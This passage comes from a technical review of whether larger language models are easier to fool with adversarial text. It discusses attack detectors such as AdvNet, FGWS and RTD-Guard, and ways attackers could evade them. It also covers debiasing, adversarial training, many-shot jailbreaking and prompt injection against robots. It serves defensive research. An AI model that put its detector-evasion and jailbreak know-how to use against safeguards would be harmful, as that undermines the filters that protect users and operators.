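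A second group of explanations concerns input length. Newer and larger models can often read much longer prompts, and *Silent Egress* points out that this gives attackers more room. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour could overcome a model's safety training, and that longer prompts were more successful. Howe and colleagues note that nobody knew whether this was due to the number of bad examples or whether models built for long prompts are more susceptible in general. Giving every model a prompt of the same length would help separate these explanations. Length cannot explain results such as those on Spam, where the attack added only ten tokens.

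Differences in training can easily outweigh the effect of size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at four stages of its training. The templates succeeded on every request before any chat training, on 50% after training on good example answers, on 67% after further training on preferences between answers, and on 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. By comparison, making Qwen2.5 fourteen times larger lowered the templates' success rate by 5 percentage points.

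Safety training can protect a model against one attack while making it more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training lowered the success rate of repeated rewriting from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the gradient search from 36% to 67%. If a developer gives only its larger models this kind of training, those models could look safer or more vulnerable than the smaller ones, depending on which attack a researcher uses.

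*RIPA* (2026) illustrates how hard these causes are to separate. It tested prompt injection against robots controlled by language models. Every attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, while the most direct attack never succeeded against a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The researchers warned that their models differed in family and safety training as well as size, and concluded only that size alone does not make a model robust. Evidence for link C calls for the same caution. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that word substitutions sometimes hurt an 11-billion-parameter Llama model more than Llama models with 1 and 3 billion, but the study looked for attacks that affect some models much more than others, and the largest model could also process images.

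## What the claim means for detecting attacks

A larger model could be easier to fool and still be safer to use if a detector caught enough of the extra attacks. Biju and colleagues had a similar idea in 2022, when they welcomed their detector's better performance on the larger of two BERT models. Whether the larger model is safer depends on how much easier it is to fool and how much better the detector works on it. It also depends on whether the detector has learned to recognise attacks in general or only some accidental feature of the attacks in its training data.

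### How AdvNet works

Their detector, AdvNet, examines how a model arrived at its answer. BERT-Base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head combines information from different words in its own way. Because attacks depend on a network's exact parameters, Biju and colleagues expected a wrong answer to be easier to disturb than a right one. For each input, the detector goes through these steps:

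1. It leaves the fine-tuned model's parameters fixed and attaches a gate to each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output.
2. It adjusts the gates over ten rounds to make the model as confident as possible in the answer it originally gave, whether or not that answer is correct.
3. It keeps the heads whose gates have reached at least 80% of the highest gate's value and switches off the others. If the remaining heads give a different answer, it lowers the threshold until they give the original one.
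4. It reverses the gates in the middle third of the layers, turning off the heads that were on and turning on the ones that were off. It then records the new answer and its confidence.
5. It reads off a prediction after each layer except the last, using small classifiers that Biju and colleagues trained beforehand. It counts how many of these predictions match the original answer and how often they change from one layer to the next.
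6. It passes all these numbers to a small neural network, which judges whether someone has altered the text.

Each gate's value $g$ comes from an adjustable number $p$ through the formula

$$g = \frac{p^6}{p^6+(1-p)^6},$$

which pushes gates towards 0 or 1. A $p$ of 0.6 gives a gate of 0.92, and a $p$ of 0.4 gives 0.08. Usually only 20 to 40 of BERT-Base's 144 heads stayed on. The small network receives the 144 values of $p$, four numbers from step 4 and 13 from step 5, which makes 161 in all.

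Wrong answers were more fragile on most tasks. On SST-2's film reviews, reversing the middle layers changed the answer for 12.3% of ordinary texts and 34.2% of altered ones. On SNLI, the figures were 2.8% and 96.0%. But on three of the ten tasks, answers were slightly more likely to change for ordinary texts than for altered ones. The gates were the most useful part of the input. AdvNet classified 82.9% of the SST-2 texts correctly from the gates alone, compared with 90.7% with all 161 numbers.

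### The size comparison

Biju and colleagues tested AdvNet on ten tasks with eleven kinds of attack, including TextFooler, synonym swaps, deleted words and misspellings. They report 5,686 altered texts in total, but their counts for the individual tasks add up to 6,243. They trained the detector on 70% of the data and tested it on 20%. The table shows its accuracy, the percentage of ordinary and altered texts that it judged correctly.

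| Task | BERT-Small (25M) | BERT-Base (108M) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.57 | 90.74 | 12.17 |
| Yelp | 76.72 | 87.68 | 10.96 |
| AG News | 78.63 | 91.78 | 13.15 |
| MRPC | 75.05 | 84.61 | 9.56 |
| IMDB | 74.09 | 81.18 | 7.09 |
| SNLI | 72.07 | 82.50 | 10.43 |
| RTE | 73.64 | 80.43 | 6.79 |
| MNLI | 64.26 | 72.61 | 8.35 |
| QQP | 68.71 | 75.27 | 6.56 |
| QNLI | 74.47 | 86.07 | 11.60 |

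The paper reports an average gain of 10.76%, but the differences in its table average 9.67 percentage points. Treating the figure as a relative gain doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the average relative gain is about 13%. Some of the test sets were small. IMDB had only 321 altered texts, with about 64 probably used for testing, so a gain of 7 points there could easily be luck. But BERT-Base did better on all ten tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck.

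The reason is much less clear. Biju and colleagues suggest that a model with more layers encodes more information and that its heads have more distinct roles. A more mundane explanation is that AdvNet received more inputs from the larger model. The usual version of BERT-Small has 4 layers of 8 heads, which would give AdvNet 41 numbers per text instead of 161.

The altered texts in BERT-Base's test set may also have been easier to spot. Each model's test set contained the texts that had fooled that model, so the two sets differed. If BERT-Base took more edits to fool, its altered texts would look stranger, and any detector might do better on them. Running a detector that ignores the model's internals on both sets would have checked this, but Biju and colleagues report only one set of results for each rival detector, not one for each model size.

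All these explanations are compatible with BERT-Base being harder to attack than BERT-Small, and none involves spurious cues. The comparison covers just one pair of small models, so the gain may not continue at larger sizes. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so AdvNet would receive 5,205 numbers per text. With only a few thousand altered texts to learn from, this small network could easily find accidental patterns in those numbers. The detector would also have to run ten rounds of gate adjustment on a 70-billion-parameter model for every input.

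### Attacks missing from the detector's training

An attacker can use a method that the detector's developers never saw. Biju and colleagues simulated this by training AdvNet on some of the eleven attack types and testing it on the others. Averaged over the ten tasks, its accuracy on the unseen types was 62% after training on a quarter of the types, 69% after half and 76% after three quarters, compared with 83% when it trained on every type. Guessing would give about 50% if ordinary and altered texts were equally common.

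Biju and colleagues attribute most of this drop to having less training data, noting that accuracy on unseen types was close to accuracy on the whole test set. On SST-2, for example, AdvNet trained on three quarters of the types scored 82.7% on the unseen ones and 80.7% overall.

In another of their experiments, AdvNet still beat the rival detectors on most tasks when they kept every attack type but cut the training examples to 40%. When they trained it on half of the attack types, which should leave roughly half of the examples, it beat them on only two of the ten tasks. So a detector also seems to need examples of many different attacks, and developers can't collect examples of attacks that don't exist yet.

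### How much vulnerability can better detection offset?

Let $A$ be the attack success rate and $D$ the detection rate, meaning the share of successful attacks that the detector catches. The share of attacks that fool the model and also escape the detector is

$$U = A\,(1-D).$$

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against a small model and 60% of the time against a large one, and the detector catches 74% of the successful attacks on the small model and 83% of those on the large one. These detection rates are close to AdvNet's average accuracies on the two BERT models, but accuracy also depends on false alarms, so this is only an illustration. Then $U$ is 13% for the small model and 10.2% for the large one. The large model is easier to fool, but fewer attacks on it succeed undetected. At these detection rates, $U$ would be higher for the large model only if attacks on it succeeded more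 than about 76% of the time, since $0.13/0.17 \approx 0.76$.

More generally, the large model comes out ahead as long as

$$\frac{A_{\text{large}}}{A_{\text{small}}} < \frac{1-D_{\text{small}}}{1-D_{\text{large}}}.$$

With these detection rates, the right-hand side is about 1.5. Measured ratios between model sizes are often much smaller, such as 1.06 for the two sizes of BERT that Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned directly. But in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, attacks on DeBERTa classifiers succeeded more than twice as often against the large version as against the base one.

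The result is sensitive to the detection rate. If attackers switched to a new method and detection on the large model fell from 83% to 76%, $U$ would rise to 14.4%. $U$ would then be higher for the large model than for the small one, unless detection on the small model also fell.

If larger models are harder to attack, as they are on many classification tasks, better detection is a second advantage. So if AdvNet's result held for other models and attacks, it would be good news whether or not the 2022 claim is true.

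### Looking for altered words

Some detectors rely less on the attacked model's internals, so there is less reason to expect their performance to vary with its size. The simplest uses word frequency. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attack programs tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When the PWWS attack altered IMDB reviews, a typical replaced word had appeared roughly 1,000 times in the training data and its substitute about 80 times.

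Their detector, FGWS, undoes this by swapping each rare word for its most common synonym or near neighbour and running the model on the text again. If the model's confidence in its original classification falls by more than a set amount, FGWS flags the text as altered. In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" and "sweet" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's classification changed from positive to negative. FGWS changed the two words back, and RoBERTa's confidence that the review was positive returned to 99.9%.

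When PWWS attacked RoBERTa, FGWS caught 76.4% of the altered IMDB reviews and raised false alarms on 9.3% of ordinary ones. On the much shorter texts of SST-2, it caught 65.6%, with 11.4% false alarms. Mozes and colleagues also tested FGWS on two small pre-BERT networks. On IMDB, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 82.3% for RoBERTa and 83.9% and 77.4% for the small networks. On SST-2, the score was clearly higher for RoBERTa, at 74.2% compared with about 64% for each small network. These models differ in architecture as well as size, but at least on IMDB, moving to a far larger model made little difference to detection.

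*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces word counts with ELECTRA, a language model related to BERT that appeared in the experiments on word overlap. During pretraining, ELECTRA learns to spot words that another network has swapped into a text, so it can look for the edits made by word-substitution attacks without further training. RTD-Guard masks the five words that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, then checks whether the attacked model's confidence in its answer changes by more than about 0.3.

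Zhu and colleagues compared it with FGWS and other detectors on attacks against a fine-tuned BERT. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that each detector caught when 10% of ordinary texts set off a false alarm. (TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules about grammar and meaning.)

| Attack | FGWS, AG News | RTD-Guard, AG News | FGWS, IMDB | RTD-Guard, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
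| TextFooler | 82.4 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 98.5 |
| PWWS | 91.0 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 98.1 |
| BAE | 65.0 | 98.1 | 62.1 | 98.0 |
| TF-adj | 64.1 | 100 | 72.6 | 96.3 |

FGWS did worst on BAE and TF-adj, which choose words that suit the context and so rely less on rare ones. RTD-Guard did almost equally well on all four attacks. It also worked better with larger versions of ELECTRA, from 14 million to 335 million parameters. A larger detector therefore helped the defender, but Zhu and colleagues did not vary the size of the attacked model.

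They also left out misspellings and other character-level attacks, reasoning that spell-checkers can often filter them. That may be too optimistic. According to *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a character-level attack called Charmer has high success rates against both BERT and large language models.

A 10% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 texts are successful attacks and the detector catches 98 of them. It would also flag about 9,990 ordinary texts, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A developer could lower the false-alarm rate, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

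### Using the model's explanations

Sabir, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Alert-ME*, built an attack detector from methods for explaining a model's answers. It works out how much each word contributed to an answer, using the attention weights in every layer and the gradients of the answer with respect to those weights. It then summarises how these contributions are spread over the text, adds some word-frequency measures, and passes the result to a small classifier. A model tends to label an ordinary text using words that matter to the text's meaning, and Sabir and colleagues expected an attack to shift the model's attention to irrelevant words.

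They trained the classifier on 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 altered by BAE, PWWS or DeepWordBug. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on ordinary and altered texts) was 89.7% across four datasets and two attacked models, BERT and RoBERTa. It did not do worse on attacks outside its training data. Its median accuracy was 95.5% on TextFooler and 94.0% on TextBugger, compared with 83.5% on BAE, which it was trained on. It did better on new attacks than AdvNet, but these attacks were similar to ones in its training data. TextFooler swaps synonyms much as PWWS does, and TextBugger makes character edits much as DeepWordBug does.

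Unlike FGWS and RTD-Guard, this detector depends heavily on the attacked model, because it uses that model's attention weights and gradients. Its performance could well improve or worsen as the model gets larger, but Sabir and colleagues did not test this either. Median accuracy was 93.0% for BERT and 91.5% for RoBERTa, but that compares model families rather than sizes.

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare. RDE is a detector that flags a text when the model's internal representation of it is unusual for the label the model predicted. Sabir and colleagues found that RDE caught 0.2% of altered texts on SST-2 with BERT. Another study, also using BERT on SST-2, found that RDE caught 62.9% of texts altered by TextFooler. The studies used different mixtures of attacks and set RDE up differently, but the gap is wide enough that a single detection rate is weak evidence of how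 well RDE works.

### Would these detectors catch an attack that uses a spurious cue?

If larger models were easier to attack because they relied on spurious cues, a defender would most want to catch attacks that use those cues. AdvNet's eleven attacks delete, replace, reorder or misspell existing text, and none of them uses such cues. The most direct way to exploit a cue is to add it to the text, as Wallace and colleagues did when they put "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses.

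FGWS would probably miss that attack, because it only replaces rare words and "nobody" is common in SNLI's training data. A word usually has to be fairly common in the training data for a model to learn that it predicts a label. ELECTRA might flag a stray "nobody" at the start of a sentence, because the word is out of place there. It would be much less likely to flag a grammatical addition such as "and green is not red", which misled GPT-4 in Yuan and colleagues' tests. These are predictions from how the detectors work, and no published experiment seems to have tested them.

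Detectors also tend to do worst on natural language inference, where researchers have documented spurious cues most thoroughly. AdvNet's lowest accuracy on BERT-Base was on MNLI, an inference dataset. RTD-Guard and Alert-ME were tested only on single texts, such as reviews and news stories, and not on the sentence pairs used in inference.

### Spurious cues in the detectors themselves

A detector is also a classifier, so it can learn a shortcut from its own data. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case. Most attack programs stop as soon as the model's answer changes, so the model is usually unsure of its new, wrong answer. A detector can therefore do well by flagging every text on which the model is unsure. Low confidence is a spurious cue because it results from the attacker's decision to stop early, not from the text having been altered.

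To remove the cue, Yin and colleagues continued each attack until the model was at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. People rated how close the resulting texts were in meaning to the originals at 3.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for the usual attacks on SST-2. The table shows the percentage of altered SST-2 texts that several detectors caught, with false alarms on at most 10% of ordinary texts.

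| Detector | TextFooler, stops early | TextFooler, continues | BAE, stops early | BAE, continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence alone | 64.0 | 31.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 |
| RDE | 62.9 | 31.9 | 44.2 | 19.5 |
| FGWS | 62.9 | 61.8 | 37.6 | 20.4 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 | 62.0 | 45.9 | 51.4 |

RDE caught about as many altered texts as a detector that used only the model's confidence, and its detection rate fell by about half when the attacks continued. A detector that flagged 10% of texts at random would catch only 10% of the altered ones, so Yin and colleagues are too harsh in calling such results worse than random guessing. FGWS remained effective against TextFooler but not against BAE.

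The performance of ADDMU, the paper's own detector, dropped little or even improved when attackers pushed up the model's confidence. ADDMU masks random words in the text and switches off random parts of the network, then measures how much the model's answer varies. This still works on high-confidence attacks because a model can be very confident in an answer that small changes would alter.

AdvNet was not among the detectors compared, but it may use the same cue. If a model gives its wrong answer with low confidence, reversing some of its heads will easily change that answer. This could explain part of the difference between model sizes. If BERT-Base is more confident than BERT-Small on ordinary texts, and attacks on both models stop just after the answer changes, the contrast in confidence between ordinary and altered texts would be sharper for BERT-Base. Detection would then be easier for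 BERT-Base even if its wrong answers were no more fragile in other respects. Repeating the comparison with attacks that continue until the model is 90% confident in the wrong answer would test this.

AdvNet's data contain another possible shortcut. Biju and colleagues included ordinary texts only if the model had classified them correctly, and altered texts only if they had fooled it. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the model's mistakes, without learning anything about attacks. In real use, models also misclassify ordinary texts, and such a detector would report each of those texts as an attack. They are the minority examples that the detector needs, and they would be easy to add to its training and test data.

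Some of the attacks that a detector appears to miss aren't valid, because the alteration changed the text's true label. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel the altered reviews. The true sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the BAE texts from SST-2 that ADDMU missed, but in only 13.6% of those it detected. In one missed text, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen", so a model that classifies it as negative is correct. If these shares hold for all the BAE texts, ADDMU caught about 65% of the valid attacks, compared with 45.9% of all the BAE texts.

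### Attacking the detector

Detectors built on language models may share the weaknesses of the models they protect. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, studied this for a different task, deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They disguised machine-written texts in twelve ways, such as adding typos or paraphrasing, and the detectors' performance fell by 35% on average. Two of the detectors were RoBERTa models of different sizes. Their score is the chance that they rank a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing scores 50%. When the attacks edited only characters, such as by adding typos or swapping letters for look-alikes, the large model's score fell from 89% to about 51%. The base model's fell from 83% to about 30%, which means it got most comparisons backwards.

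Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. An attacker who knows about it can choose the edits most likely to fool both the model and the detector, so the calculation of undetected attacks would give too low a figure.

The available evidence suggests that evading detection makes attacks less likely to succeed. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* describes a detector meant to recognise attacks of any type. When existing attacks had to produce text this detector was unlikely to flag, their success rates fell sharply. Mozes and colleagues allowed attacks to use only substitutes as common as the words they replaced, which removes the signal FGWS relies on. This restriction also left the attacks with fewer words to choose from and made them much less successful.

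*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense* also tested random changes as a defence. Before classifying a text, the defender might insert an adverb, swap in a synonym, have a language model replace a word, or translate the text into another language and back. A single round of changes undid more than half of the attacks. Attackers can respond by searching for edits that work on average over many random changes, a method that has defeated similar defences for images. For text, this method raised the attacks' success rate only slightly.

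However, these tests mostly took existing attacks and added a restriction. An attack designed around a particular detector might do much better. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that such attacks could get past ten proposed detectors of adversarial images. RTD-Guard would be an obvious target, since ELECTRA is public and an attacker could run every candidate edit through it first. AdvNet would probably be harder to evade, because the attacker would need to control which heads the model relies on as well as its answer. A larger model has more heads to control, which might favour the defender, but Biju and colleagues' eleven attacks all targeted BERT, and none was designed to evade AdvNet.

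## What the claim means for training defences and choosing a model size

Instead of adding a detector, which leaves the underlying model unchanged, a developer can try to train a model that is harder to fool. If the 2022 claim is right that larger models are easier to attack because they rely more on spurious cues, then removing that reliance should lower the attack success rate, and so should choosing a smaller model. Removing the reliance seems to work against attacks that use the cue, but there is little evidence that it helps against other attacks. Choosing a smaller model is an unreliable defence.

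### Making a cue less useful

One approach is to add minority examples to the training data. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) did this with a program that looks for the words that probably determine a text's label, replaces them with their antonyms and reverses the label. From the positive review "the pizza was amazing", it might make the negative review "the pizza was awful".

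In Eisenstein's toy data with $\alpha = 0.6$, positive pizza reviews make up 40% of the data and negative ones 10%. Adding a copy of every review with its sentiment and label reversed makes positive and negative pizza reviews equally common, so "pizza" no longer predicts sentiment. But the program that writes the copies has to change the words that express sentiment. If it changed "the small pizza was amazing" to "the large pizza was amazing" and labelled the result negative, it would add a mislabelled review.

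A second approach keeps the data and changes how much the model learns from each example. In a method called product of experts, the developer first trains a simple model that sees only the cues. The main model then trains in combination with it:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{cue}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the cue model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined probabilities equal the cue model's. When the correct label is contradiction, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, so the main model learns little from the example. When the correct label is entailment, the loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the cue model gets wrong. The developer discards the cue model after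 training.

A third approach retrains only the network's final layer, on data with equal numbers of examples for each combination of cue and label. It assumes that the network already represents the core features but gives them too little weight.

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these and other methods in 2026, using the cues their program had found. The table shows accuracy on HANS for models trained on MNLI, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, both in per cent.

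| Model | Training | HANS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Ordinary | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| BERT-Base | Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| BERT-Base | Product of experts, rare groups upweighted | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| BERT-Base | Final layer retrained | no gain | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Ordinary | 74.5 | 55.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Product of experts | 78.0 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-Base | Product of experts, rare groups upweighted | 78.6 | 61.8 |
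| RoBERTa-Base | Final layer retrained | no gain | 72.1 |

Debiasing can clearly reduce reliance on known cues, but the method that worked best on one task did poorly on the other. On HANS, switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than any of the debiasing methods. On CivilComments, RoBERTa was worse than BERT before debiasing and needed it just as much.

BERT's 12.6-point gain on HANS may also be less impressive than it looks. Tu and colleagues got BERT-Base to 62.5% without debiasing, up from an earlier result of 53.8%, and attributed the improvement to longer fine-tuning.

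Removing a cue can also create a new weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two toxicity classifiers with product of experts. The list of cues for the first included mentions of demographic identities, while the list for the second contained only insults. For all eight identities they checked, the first classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned the identity, but it missed more toxic ones, which would help someone trying to get abuse past a moderation system.

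Developers also have to deal with several cues at once. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) found it hard to reduce several known biases together. Adding training pairs with swapped, substituted or paraphrased text helped on several adversarial test sets, but not all.

### Training on related tasks

All these methods require a person or program to identify the cues first. Tu and colleagues tried multi-task training, which avoids this step. They trained one network on several datasets at once, giving each dataset its own final layer and adding the losses together. For natural language inference, they combined MNLI with SNLI, the Quora paraphrase questions and PAWS. For paraphrase identification, they combined the Quora questions with MNLI, SNLI and HANS. The table gives percentage accuracy on challenge sets, including a second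 version of PAWS made from Wikipedia sentences.

| Model | Training | HANS | PAWS (Quora) | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | One task | 62.5 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT base | Several tasks | 68.2 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa base | One task | 74.1 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa base | Several tasks | 72.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

Multi-task training helped both models on PAWS. On HANS it helped BERT but not RoBERTa, and the large RoBERTa did not gain either (77.1% with one task, 75.7% with several). Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa could already learn what it needed from MNLI's minority examples. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by about a point for both base models, but rose slightly on ordinary Quora pairs.

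The extra challenge sets did not account for most of the improvement. When Tu and colleagues left HANS out of the paraphrase training, BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 points when they left out MNLI.

Removing the 228 minority examples from the Quora data lowered BERT's PAWS accuracy from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to its score when trained on only one task. Removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. By contrast, removing MNLI's minority examples had little more effect than removing random MNLI pairs. So the extra tasks apparently helped the model learn more from the few exceptions in its main task, as greater size and better pretraining also seem to do.

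On HANS, moving from BERT base to BERT large gained 8.9 points, while multi-task training, which adds data, gained 5.7. On the Quora version of PAWS, the larger model gained 4.0 points and multi-task training gained 9.8. A developer worried about a particular cue may therefore gain more from adding data than from using a larger or smaller model.

### Does removing cues stop attacks?

These results come from challenge sets, whose examples are fixed, whereas an attacker can search for whatever weaknesses remain after debiasing. Studies of debiasing usually do not measure attack success, and no published study seems to report both challenge-set accuracy and attack success before and after debiasing a language model.

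In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) report the most direct test on a natural cue. They fine-tuned a small ELECTRA model on SNLI, then attacked it by putting trigger words in front of the hypotheses. They found these words with an older network, using the method of Wallace and colleagues. To repair the model, they trained it for one more pass on 6,000 SNLI pairs, half of which had triggers in front of the hypothesis but kept their correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

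| Correct label | Before repair, no trigger | Before repair, trigger | After repair, no trigger | After repair, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 25.8 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 25.8 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 83.6 | 91.2 | 92.0 |

A little extra training removed almost all of the damage but lowered scores on ordinary entailment and neutral pairs by one or two points. This supports link B for attacks that use a known cue. But Verma and Agarwal did not search for new triggers against the repaired model, so it might be just as vulnerable to different words.

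Oddly, the repaired model was also more accurate with triggers than without them, by 2.7 points on neutral pairs. Each trigger was meant for pairs with a particular correct label, such as "nobody" for entailment and "cats" for neutral. If the extra training data followed the same scheme, "nobody" at the start of a hypothesis would have become a sign of entailment, and the model may have learned a new shortcut that reversed the old one. Adding "nobody" to the start of hypotheses in contradiction pairs would test this.

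Other evidence suggests that gains on a challenge set may not carry over to attacks in general. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, training BERT with product of experts raised its accuracy on the HANS challenge set to 63.8%. But the same model scored between 23% and 30% on the three rounds of ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Training on related data does not reliably help against attacks either. When Turbal and colleagues used transfer learning on GPT-2, its accuracy at recognising gender bias rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 39.7% to 47.8%. Training on all the tasks together, as Tu and colleagues did, may work better than training on them one after another, but this is a guess because Tu and colleagues did not attack their models.

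### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does not require anyone to know why an attack works. The developer attacks the model, labels the attacked texts correctly and trains on them. Howe and colleagues started from their fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers and repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 texts from the training set, using the current version of the model.
2. Add the attacked texts, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
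3. Train the model on 1,000 texts, of which up to 800 come from the pool and the rest are ordinary training texts. Once the pool is large enough to choose from, favour recent attacks and those that still produce a high loss.
4. Strengthen the attack and start again.

The fourth step matters because an attack of fixed strength soon stops fooling the model. Howe and colleagues increased the GCG attack's search steps from 8 to 64 during training.

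On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. With further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. On the Spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterward. That training used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining.

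Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. For example, if a large model has ten times the parameters of a small one, each round takes about ten times as much computation. If the small model needs 20 rounds and the large one needs 8, the large model learns from less than half as many attacked texts but uses about four times the computation. A developer would then prefer the large model if attacked examples were scarce, or the small one if computing power were.

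Larger models that were harder to attack at the start kept that advantage, but adversarial training did not increase it.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Howe and colleagues also tested whether the training protected models against attacks they had not seen. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text to the end of the input, and model size did not affect how much of the protection carried over.

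Training on random strings, a weak attack, helped small models resist the stronger GCG attack more than it helped large models. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models are vulnerable for simpler reasons, so just seeing unexpected text at the end of an input helps them.

Larger models did better when the attack string moved. With the string inserted 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. But when the string came at the beginning, no size was reliably protected. (That last test was expensive, so they ran it on only one training run per model.)

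The models may have partly learned to ignore the end of the text, because odd text near the end never changed the correct answer in their training data. This shortcut would work against GCG and BEAST but fail against a string at the start. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whether or not it is right, developers should vary the position of the attack during training.

Updating the attacker as well as the model during training may also help protection carry over to other kinds of attack. Li and colleagues did this in 2025 for classifiers that detect machine-written text. Their attack program learned which words most affected the classifier's output, while the classifier trained on the program's latest edits. Across 16 kinds of attack, the average success rate was 5.53%, 0.67 percentage points lower than with the best rival defence.

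### Who gains when both sides spend more?

A defence that works today may fail against an attacker with more computing power. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation $A$ an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts after a developer has spent computation $D$ on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line:

$$\log A \approx s \log D + c.$$

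If the developer doubles the computation used for defence, $D$, the attacker has to multiply the computation used for the attack, $A$, by $2^s$ to keep the same success rate. The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size tested. With $s = 0.5$, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computation. If both sides doubled their computation, the attacker would therefore succeed more often than before. The slope was even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

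The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2022 claim. If this trend continued, attacking very large models would eventually take more compute than defending them. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had about 12 billion parameters and the tasks were fairly simple.

The calculation also leaves out how many texts the attacker needs to attack. $A$ measures the resources needed to attack a single text, whereas the developer spends $D$ once to protect the model on every text. An attacker who needs to get a million spam emails through a filter therefore needs far more resources than one who needs to get a single email through, unless one string works on many emails.

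### Adversarial training can increase reliance on cues

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can make models rely more on spurious cues.

Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$. Some are core features and the rest are spurious but correlated with them. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. An attacker may change the features by any $\delta$ whose size, measured by a norm $\|\delta\|_p$, is at most $\epsilon$. The worst the attacker can do is

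$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1.$$

The attack therefore adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the model's ordinary error. Adversarial training is designed to keep this extra error small, and it can do so by spreading the weights over more features, including spurious ones.

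Suppose the training data has one core feature and one spurious cue, and the two are always equal. One model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature, and another puts a weight of ½ on each. They make identical predictions on the training data, but an attacker can't always shift their outputs by the same amount. The table gives the largest possible shift as a multiple of $\epsilon$.

| What the attacker's limit applies to | Core feature only | Both features |
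|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes ($\ell_1$) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Straight-line length of the change ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest change to any one feature ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change to any one feature, with the cue on a scale three times as large | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the first two limits, the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between the features, so using the cue makes the model harder to attack. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so using the cue offers no protection unless the cue varies over a larger range than the core feature. In the last row, the cue's values are three times as large, so a weight of ⅙ has the same effect as a weight of ½ at the original scale, and the attacker's change to the cue has less effect.

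A real spurious cue only partly matches the core feature, so relying on it lowers accuracy somewhat. Moayeri and colleagues found that the gain in robustness outweighs this loss as the attacker's budget grows. Once the correlation no longer holds, a model that uses the cue does worse than one that uses only core features.

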